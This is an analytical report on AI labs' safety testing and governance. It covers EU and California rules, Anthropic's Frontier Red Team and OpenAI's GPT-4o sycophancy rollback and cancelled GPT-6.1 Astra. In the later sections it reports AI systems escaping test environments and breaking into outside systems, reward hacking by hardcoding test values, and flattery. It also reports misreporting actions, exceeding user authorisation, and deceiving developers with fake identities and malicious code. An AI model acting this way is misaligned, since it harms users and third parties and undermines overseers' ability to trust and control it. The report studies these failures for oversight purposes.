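However, regulators could learn about a rushed test as late as three weeks after customers start using the model. Companies normally give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version. That version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not describe the testers' resources.

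If a signatory finds the risks unacceptable, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. The second assessment also needs compute, so a company that budgets for only one may be tempted to pass the model the first time.

Resources for risk staff are a less established part of companies' own safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks under nine headings, including accountability and the timing of evaluations, but has no heading for resources. METR (2025) included a resources heading in a template for frameworks that follow the Code.

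### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will have to rely heavily on what companies report about their own tests.

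The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, drawing on experience representing AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the riskiest class of models got additional questions about their legal duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The topics she named did not include the staff or compute of internal teams.

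Two incidents during testing then became the main test of the new powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic had each volunteered some documents, but the AI Office did not think these were enough and followed up with formal requests. Constantin relays this account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

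Lawyers told reporters that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. If the Act does not cover research, regulators may be able to ask whether a company's risk team had enough compute to assess a model for release, but not whether it had enough to supervise dangerous experiments months earlier.

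Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month. In a case about how a company contained its agents, investigators might ask who was responsible for the tests and what resources those people had. So far the public part of the dispute has been about security.

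### California's Senate Bill 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out, but the law does not specify how many staff or how much compute the company must provide.

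A company could, however, make its own promise enforceable by including it in the framework. If it wrote down a processor quota for its evaluators, it would have to provide the quota or publish and justify a change. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's 2023 blog post created no comparable duty. But enforceability now gives a company's lawyers a good reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

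The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

Members of a team like Superalignment might get little help from this. A company that refuses a request for processors violates nothing unless its framework promised them, and the danger from missing research is rarely specific. Product policy staff who work on everyday harms may not count as protected employees. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a confidential tool that the AI Office opened in August, which people in Europe who work with AI providers can also use to report suspected violations.

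### Internal auditors

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed another check in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. Internal auditors examine whether a company's risk management works and report to the board instead of senior management. Banks and other large companies already employ them. Schuett argued that auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that they add friction, can come to serve senior managers' interests, and help only if they can recognise bad practice.

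Auditing compute could be quite simple. An auditor could compare a team's promised budget with the processor logs, count the team's refused requests, and list the tests it had to abandon. If an auditor had asked OpenAI in the summer of 2023 how it would calculate the 20%, the company would have had to choose a definition or tell the board that it had none.

The Code's recommended structure for large signatories includes internal audit, but a company can use an equivalent or comply with the Act in another way. Judging whether a team's compute was adequate is also harder than checking whether the team received it. An auditor would need to know how many runs a reliable agent test takes and whether a test using less compute would have found the same failures, so auditors may need their own engineers.

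## Anthropic: a testing team inside the policy division

Anthropic's policy division had its own team for testing new models, the Frontier Red Team. Logan Graham helped found it in 2022, and by September 2025 it had about 15 researchers. They worked under Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, who had earlier worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI.

According to Goldman, Graham has a doctorate in machine learning and spent two years advising Britain's prime minister on science and technology. The team included three physicists, a bioengineering expert and a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Graham said his team attacked Anthropic's own models to protect society from them, whereas most red teams attack a company's systems to protect the company. The team looked mainly at biology, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own.

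Anthropic's other safety teams reported to its technical leaders, and the red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also closer to research and security. Clark called putting the testing team in the policy division a "very intentional decision", because he wanted the team's evidence to inform public debate as well as the company. The team therefore had a duty to publish. In August 2025 it started a blog and gave a talk at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, about how Claude had done in hacking contests.

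Jen Weedon, who had told Goldman that a red team's position shapes its incentives, thought the placement presented catastrophic risks as political and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. Clark gave an example of how the team's two purposes mix. He said Anthropic's forecast to the White House, to expect "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", came directly from the kinds of tests the team was running. He trusted the scores because nobody had published the questions, so no model could have learned the answers. But the secrecy also meant officials who read the forecast could not check the tests behind it.

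### The engineers' work

A 2025 job advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, shows what the team's daily work involved. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.) The engineers connected Claude to new tools to find the limits of its abilities in a given field. They built isolated software environments that could run thousands of agent tests at once. One project cut evaluation time from days to minutes, and another monitored models during training and detected sudden jumps in ability. The engineers also built tools that let specialists such as biologists write new tests quickly.

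The advertised salary was $280,000 to $425,000. If 15 people each earned the midpoint, their salaries would total about $5.3 million a year, not counting any spending on processors.

The team clearly had its own engineers, but outsiders cannot tell whether it had its own processors or had to ask for time on shared ones. According to the advertisement, new engineers would work on the company's "existing distributed systems". It gives no compute budget for the team, and no figure seems to be public. Under the 2026 version of the scaling policy, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic does not define "sufficient", so this promise has the same weakness as the EU Code's "appropriate" resources.

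Anthropic exaggerated when it told applicants that their code "determines whether models with unprecedented capabilities get released". The code produced evidence, and two executives made the decision.

### From a test to a decision

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every Claude model under ASL-2, the baseline. A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

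In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance. From then on, it had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change gave the testers more freedom to improve their methods and to judge what counted as "far enough".

At the same time, Anthropic admitted some lapses under the first version. Its latest round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

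Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the procedure used in early 2025. The Frontier Red Team evaluated the model and wrote a Capability Report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, then reviewed the report and wrote a critique. Both documents went to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decided which safety level applied. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the final report.

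The red team could not block a release under this procedure. It had good access, including to versions of the model that almost never refused a request, and its report was guaranteed to reach the people who decided, together with critics' comments. Google's Bard reviewers had no such guarantee, since their manager could rewrite their evaluation before senior leaders saw it.

### Ten days in February 2025

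In mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, senior members of the safety team sent Amodei a message, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). They worried that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. At the time, Anthropic was about to close an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

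Five members of the red team were at a conference in California when they learned that a controlled trial had produced worrying results. They studied the data in their hotel room for hours without reaching a firm answer, and Anthropic held the model back for 10 days. This account comes from a summary by Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, of a 2026 *TIME* cover story. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes writing the story with Billy Perrigo after three days inside Anthropic's headquarters.

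Bloomberg Businessweek had told the story from Amodei's side in May 2025. The red team ran tests in the hotel room with outside biosecurity experts while he joined by video. Its members offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours so that the launch could go ahead on schedule. Amodei recalls answering, "If you do that, you will not do a good job", and he told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared. (The two accounts name different towns for the conference. Their timings are compatible, because a week of testing could easily delay a launch by 10 days.)

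The testers raised the alarm but offered to rush their work, and Amodei, the chief executive, gave them more time instead. If he had accepted their offer, the same team with the same tools would have produced a hurried report, and the launch date might not have moved.

Participants in the trial had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic ran the trial once with its own employees and once with outsiders recruited through a company called Sepal. The table shows these results alongside those of three other tests.

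| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result | Result that would point to ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, outsiders | 50% with Claude, 24% without | Average of 80% with Claude |
| Planning trial, employees | 57% with Claude, 27% without | Average of 80% with Claude |
| Virology project in 13 parts | 69.7% | Above 80% (below 50% would rule it out) |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | At least 27 of 33 |
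| Virology questions with images | Above the human baseline | Expert level in every subfield |

Anthropic also calculated uplift, the average score with Claude divided by the average score without it. It was about 2.1 for both groups. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less in a real-world trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It applied a similar limit to the written plans, although they were a much weaker test than a real attempt.

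An uplift of 2.1 looks comfortably below 2.8, but the scores varied a lot. Anthropic reported the outsiders' results as 24% ± 9% and 50% ± 21%. Its description of the trial does not define the ± figures or give the number of participants. If they are standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, around averages m₁ and m₂, with n people in each group, the standard error of the logarithm of the uplift is roughly

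√( (s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)² ) / √n

With 10 people in each group, the 95% interval for the uplift would run from about 1.5 to almost 3, which includes the limit of 2.8. Keeping the whole interval below the limit would take about 14 people per group. Anthropic called these experiments small in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). It ran them only on earlier versions of the model and relied on automated tests to check that the final version was similar.

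One employee's plan scored 91%. Anthropic found that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice, and this counted heavily in the decision. But some automated tests were no longer useful. The model did so well on a public set of laboratory questions that Anthropic stopped accepting its score as evidence of safety.

The initial results were hard to interpret, so the red team and its critics argued for several extra rounds. To be cautious, the red team reported the highest score achieved by any version of the model. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approved release under ASL-2. The company sped up work on filters for weapons-related conversations and warned that its next model would quite possibly need ASL-3.

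Although Amodei called the delay "painful", it was a modest setback, far smaller than OpenAI's when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The warning about the next model probably had a more lasting effect, because it gave the people building safeguards three months to prepare.

### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

Anthropic launched the next model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo that people in similar trials had done significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Kaplan also discussed someone trying to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, and said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

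Kaplan said only that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Anthropic likewise wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and it applied them anyway. Goldman goes further and describes the ASL-3 label as a finding that the model significantly increases a user's ability to obtain such weapons.

The red team's tests had not settled the question, but they changed the terms of the release because Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. An inconclusive result therefore counted against the model, and the testers did not have to prove that it was above the threshold. Opponents of a launch usually have to prove that a product is harmful, as Facebook's engineers had to do with its ranking system. The same tests might have had no effect at a company without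 such a rule.

The new safeguards included separate AI systems, called constitutional classifiers, that scanned prompts and answers for help with weapons and blocked it. Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past all of a model's safeguards. By launch, one researcher had found such a method and received $25,000, and the company had fixed the weakness. The classifiers needed some extra compute and occasionally blocked harmless questions.

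Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are very large files, so this limit makes copying them slow. If they took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, and the company would have that long to notice.

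Anthropic wrote these requirements, judged whether it met them, and could change them. Earlier that month it had amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been realistic, since insiders are very hard to stop, but a standard constrains a company less if the company can narrow it shortly before it applies.

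The policy also allowed Anthropic to launch a model without the full safeguards. If they were not ready, Anthropic only had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, which it could do by weakening the model or blocking certain answers instead of withholding the model.

### Publicity, lobbying and sales

Graham's team also helped promote Anthropic. Wendy Anderson, a former US defence official, told Goldman that companies known for safety and transparency help shape the rules and win access to the most sensitive government work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, accused Amodei of using fear of AI to get laws that would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, thought that catastrophic risks were overblown, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley doubted that anyone had a safe and effective way to test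 AI systems.

Clark replied that the team's main purpose was to learn about safety, though he expected its work to lead to "a far larger market for AI systems". Anthropic similarly wrote in March 2025 that the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower". It argued that if it plans its tests and safeguards early, it does not have to stop and improvise when a model turns out to be dangerous. The two launches of 2025 support this, because the surprise in February caused a 10-day delay and the safeguards for Opus 4 were ready in May.

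But a team whose work speeds up launches will rarely find out what happens when its findings would stop one. Herb Lin's question about whether the company would put its business second was still unanswered after both decisions. He also pointed out that the answer depends on who is in charge at the time, and that this could change.

The team published some reassuring results, which is some evidence that it was not simply presenting alarming ones to impress Washington. In its March 2025 report, it wrote that Claude could not yet break into a realistic network of about 50 computers on its own, and that the company's models were below the level at which it would see a substantially higher risk to national security. It also reported strong progress on Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, where Claude had gone in a year from solving about 5% to about a third within five attempts. The team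 wrote some new problems to check that Claude had not just memorised old ones.

Any goodwill Anthropic had in Washington did not stop the Pentagon from declaring it a supply chain risk in early 2026, the first time the Pentagon had applied that label to an American company. The Next Web traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company's leaders upheld a rule about use even though doing so hurt the company, and that rule did not depend on test scores.

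### Everyday harms

The scaling policy covers only catastrophes. Anthropic's Usage Policy covers fraud, harassment, election lies and similar problems, and is much closer to what product policy staff at other companies write. Anthropic's Safeguards team carries out "policy vulnerability testing", in which outside experts help test models on these subjects. In 2025 Safeguards belonged to the technical side of the company, not to the policy division, which tested models for pandemic risks.

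Anthropic's summary of its safety practices has one sentence on policy vulnerability testing, with no pass mark and nothing about what happens after a bad result. The testing may well have changed some launches, but there is much less public evidence of its effect than of the red team's.

The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how written rules can shape a model directly. Anthropic has internal policies on what Claude may answer. To train the model, it generated several answers to each prompt and used automated graders, called classifiers, to score them. If any answer broke the policies, the training favoured the one that broke them least. Otherwise, it favoured the more helpful one.

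Anthropic then measured the result by sorting answers into four types:

- helpful answers that broke no rule
- answers that broke a rule
- refusals where any useful answer would have broken a rule
- refusals where another model had managed to give a useful answer within the rules

The last type counts as a mistake. On sets of difficult prompts, it fell compared with the previous model by 45% in standard mode and by 31% when the model reasoned at length first.

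This test is useful to whoever writes the rules because it counts overcaution as well as harm. Its weak point is the grading, because if the same classifiers shaped the training and scored the outcome, a rule misapplied in training would be misapplied again in scoring, and the score would look fine. People who know what the rule was meant to achieve would need to read a sample of the answers.

User testing can miss problems too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the exact values a test expected, without solving the underlying problem. User testing missed this because the cheating mostly happened after several failed attempts. Automated classifiers found it in training records, early enough for the company to reduce it before launch.

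Another team, Societal Impacts, studies how people use AI. Anthropic's published research covers subjects such as discrimination, political even-handedness and the emotional effects of chatbots. A team like this could look for harms that build up over months of use, which no test before launch can show. The scaling policy mentions societal impacts research as one way the company addresses non-catastrophic risks, but gives it no role in approving a model.

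### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 the rule that gave inconclusive results so much weight was becoming hard to work with. Claude passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so a high score no longer distinguished a dangerous model from a harmless one. The company had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but found that more powerful models were already available by the time such studies ended. On February 10 it also acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

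Version 3.0 of the scaling policy took effect two weeks later. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said Anthropic could not commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace. Kaplan told *TIME*, as The Next Web reports, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

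The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as dropping a core safety commitment and blamed growing profit incentives across AI companies. The Next Web summarised the new version as a promise only to match competitors' safety efforts, which is a little too harsh, because Anthropic also promised to keep its ASL-3 protections for biological and chemical weapons. It promised, too, to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over everyone else and could not make a strong case that the danger was contained, though it will seldom be sure that it has such a lead. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, as companies always are.

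The policy rewrite probably reduced the testers' influence, even if nobody intended it to. Under the old policy, unresolved doubt about a threshold led to a specified set of safeguards. Under the new one, a Risk Report covers all public models every three to six months and explains whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Tests can measure the risks, but the benefits include a model's value to safety research and to Anthropic's mission, and red-teamers have no special knowledge of those.

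Much of the procedure stayed the same. "Internal subject matter experts" draft the report, separate reviewers criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic also promised to show the unredacted final report to its regular-clearance staff. This gives testers some protection, because many colleagues could notice if a published version left out something important. The text does not name the Frontier Red Team.

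### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team out of the policy division and into a new Anthropic Institute, along with the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams. Clark leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. Public Policy became a separate department under Sarah Heck, a former White House official, and began setting up the company's first office in Washington.

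The split partly addresses Weedon's concern, because the people who measure dangers no longer share a department with the people who ask lawmakers to act on them. However, the institute's stated purpose is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning, so its researchers still have a public audience to think about. In July Graham called for safety standards across the industry and warned about models that hack systems and blackmail users (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*), much as a head of public policy could have done.

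The institute could also give testers more influence by bringing machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists together under a co-founder. One early recruit, the economist Zoë Hitzig, is to connect the economic research to the training of models. Anthropic wrote that what the institute learns will inform "how our company as a whole chooses to act". This states an aim but sets out no procedure, and it gives the institute no defined role in a release.

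### Claude Mythos Preview

A few weeks later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic made a much more expensive decision when it announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful to release to the public. In internal testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities by itself, and criminals could have used it to look for flaws to attack.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview instead of cancelling it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let launch partners use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This gave defenders a head start until someone else built a comparable model.

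This comes closer to satisfying Lin than either decision of 2025 did, because Anthropic withheld a product from most of the many customers who would have paid for it. The sceptics also have a point, since calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for it, and selected partners got to know the product early. Outsiders cannot easily estimate either the lost sales or the gain in reputation.

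The scaling policy had little to do with the restriction. Its thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks, which Anthropic assesses under a separate framework written for legal compliance. In 2025 the red team's doubts had led to safeguards under a written threshold, but in 2026 the leaders restricted Mythos Preview without a threshold for cyberattacks. They may have needed no rule because the evidence was so clear. A list of thousands of real flaws is easier to act on than an average score of 57% with a wide margin of error.

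Revell links Project Glasswing to the hacking abilities that Graham described, so the red team's evidence very likely contributed. But this doesn't establish who proposed keeping the model from the public, or whether anyone inside the company argued for a normal launch.

### Who runs the release evaluations now

In the 2025 job advertisement, the red team's engineers said they were responsible for the scaling policy's evaluations. Anthropic still tests models before launch, but since the move it has been less specific about who does the testing. It reported such evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5.5 without naming the team responsible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a section on reviewing models before employees start using them. These earlier reviews matter more as companies rely on their own models for research.

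The red team evidently still works on cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* under the team's name. It describes tests in which Claude gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing its transcripts, and it started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape. Large-scale automated testing had produced more records than anyone was reading closely, which could happen at any company that gives a policy team powerful tools and too few people to check the results.

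It is unclear whether the team still works on biology. Biology was one of its main subjects in 2025, and the trials that delayed one model and changed the terms for another were both about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page now lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Biology may come under national security, or another department may have taken over the biological evaluations.

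The page also describes a more outward-looking mission to produce evidence of emerging risks and build early versions of defences against them. Recent projects include a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software and a study of how advanced hacking abilities are spreading to other companies' models. This work could protect far more people than a 10-day delay did, but it could also take engineers away from testing the next Claude.

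Anthropic has not published enough to show whether the move changed the team's influence over releases. In February 2025, outsiders could see which team had written the Capability Report, which team had criticised it and who had made the decision. If Anthropic also disclosed which teams wrote its Risk Reports, outsiders could tell whether the red team still had a regular part in the process.

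## OpenAI: a release that went ahead in 2025 and one cancelled in 2026

Two months after Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet over an unclear test result, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, even though some OpenAI testers had doubts about it. The update flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In September 2026, the company cancelled a much more capable model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned release because it had done badly in safety tests.

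### A flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback showed that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

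Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new GPT-4o praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT replied "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger" when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger.

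OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

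Suppose, for illustration, that a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the rating and user scores the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then rewards flattery, even though the main signal still gives the frank answer a higher score and makes up most of the rating.

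OpenAI's engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, so only tests of the combined model could have caught the problem.

### The tests before launch

OpenAI tested the combined model on prepared sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide. Then it ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product.

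Experienced model designers also talked to the new version, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and looked for problems that automated tests might miss.

The prepared tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly reported it during these checks, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

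Although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, and the company had taken part in a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab, but none of this work had become part of the launch process.

The company could have run a basic test for flattery by showing the model 1,000 mediocre essays twice, first as the user's work and then as a stranger's, and counting how often the user got a kinder verdict. This would have cost about $20 at the 1,000 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens assumed earlier for the eating-disorder test. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain the missing test, which depended on someone deciding that flattery was worth measuring before every launch.

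The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-ups, and training the model to earn thumbs-ups had helped cause the problem. Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose 1% of conversations involve someone in distress. If approval falls from 70% to 40% in those conversations and rises from 70% to 72% in the rest, the overall figure still rises to about 71.7%. Distressed people may like flattery too, in which case it would rise further. People did like the update, and testing it on more users would only have made OpenAI more certain of that.

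### Why the testers' unease did not prevail

OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Its account uses "we" throughout, so outsiders can't tell who made the decision or whether the uneasy testers took part.

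The testers had not identified a specific failure, so nobody could quickly build a test for it. All the measurements also favoured launching despite their concerns, whereas in the worked example of the eating-disorder test, a policy team's measurements strengthened its case against a launch.

The testers could have measured their impression with a blind comparison, which would have required hardly any engineering. Suppose ten of them had each read 20 pairs of answers, one from each version of the model, without knowing which was which. If they had judged the new version's answer worse in 120 of the 200 pairs, chance would be a poor explanation, because it produces a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. (Judgments by the same person are not fully independent, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker than this figure suggests.) They could then have reread the answers they disliked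 to look for a common fault, and they might well have found flattery.

OpenAI's apology may make the mistake look more obvious than it was. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble. If testers had doubts about almost every version, executives could have learned little from their doubts about this one. A company can find out whether testers' doubts predict problems by recording their impressions before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

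### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy to its launch process. It also announced six wider changes:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block it.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and give feedback.
- It would give more weight to hands-on checks by its staff.
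- It would improve its prepared evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In the first and most far-reaching change, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when an A/B test looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations mainly to track overall progress, and they did not usually block a launch directly. But OpenAI did not say in the commitment who could block a launch or how strong a qualitative signal had to be.

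OpenAI's most detailed release rules, its *Preparedness Framework*, covered only three catastrophic dangers and did not address flattery. OpenAI had revised the framework earlier that April to make more use of automated evaluations, so that testing could keep up with more frequent model updates.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another addition, a clause under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and then publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Even with those conditions, the clause lets a less careful competitor influence OpenAI's safety rules.

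### GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI's models were working as agents, and the company was under much more pressure over safety. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

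OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had cancelled the release after researchers raised concerns during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

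Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at "scope authorization", or staying within what the user had allowed. It would proceed without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

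These failures are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the agent exceeded its instructions. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in 2% of tasks and misreports its actions in 5%. If the failures were unrelated, both would occur in 0.1% of tasks. If the agent misreported its actions every time it exceeded its instructions, both would occur in 2%. The separate scores would be the same in either case, so testers need to count how often the two failures happen together.

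Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Neither the bar nor the model's scores seem to be public. OpenAI's researchers found the problems and its head of safety systems explained them, but published accounts do not establish which team ran the tests, whether the Safety Advisory Group discussed them, or who made the final decision. Under the company's framework, the chief executive normally makes that decision.

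Comparing a new model only with its predecessor is useful but can miss a gradual rise in failures. Suppose a company tests each version on 2,000 prompts and blocks it only if it is statistically significantly worse than the last one. A measured rise in failures from 2% to 2.8% would pass, because chance could explain it. After five such rises, every version would have passed, but the failure rate would have tripled to 6%. A fixed limit on the failure rate would prevent this, as would comparing each version with the best earlier one.

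On the day the cancellation of GPT-6.1 became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks. The model created fake identities to deceive developers, argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and submitted malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model was uncertain about this and also attacked targets it had described as real.

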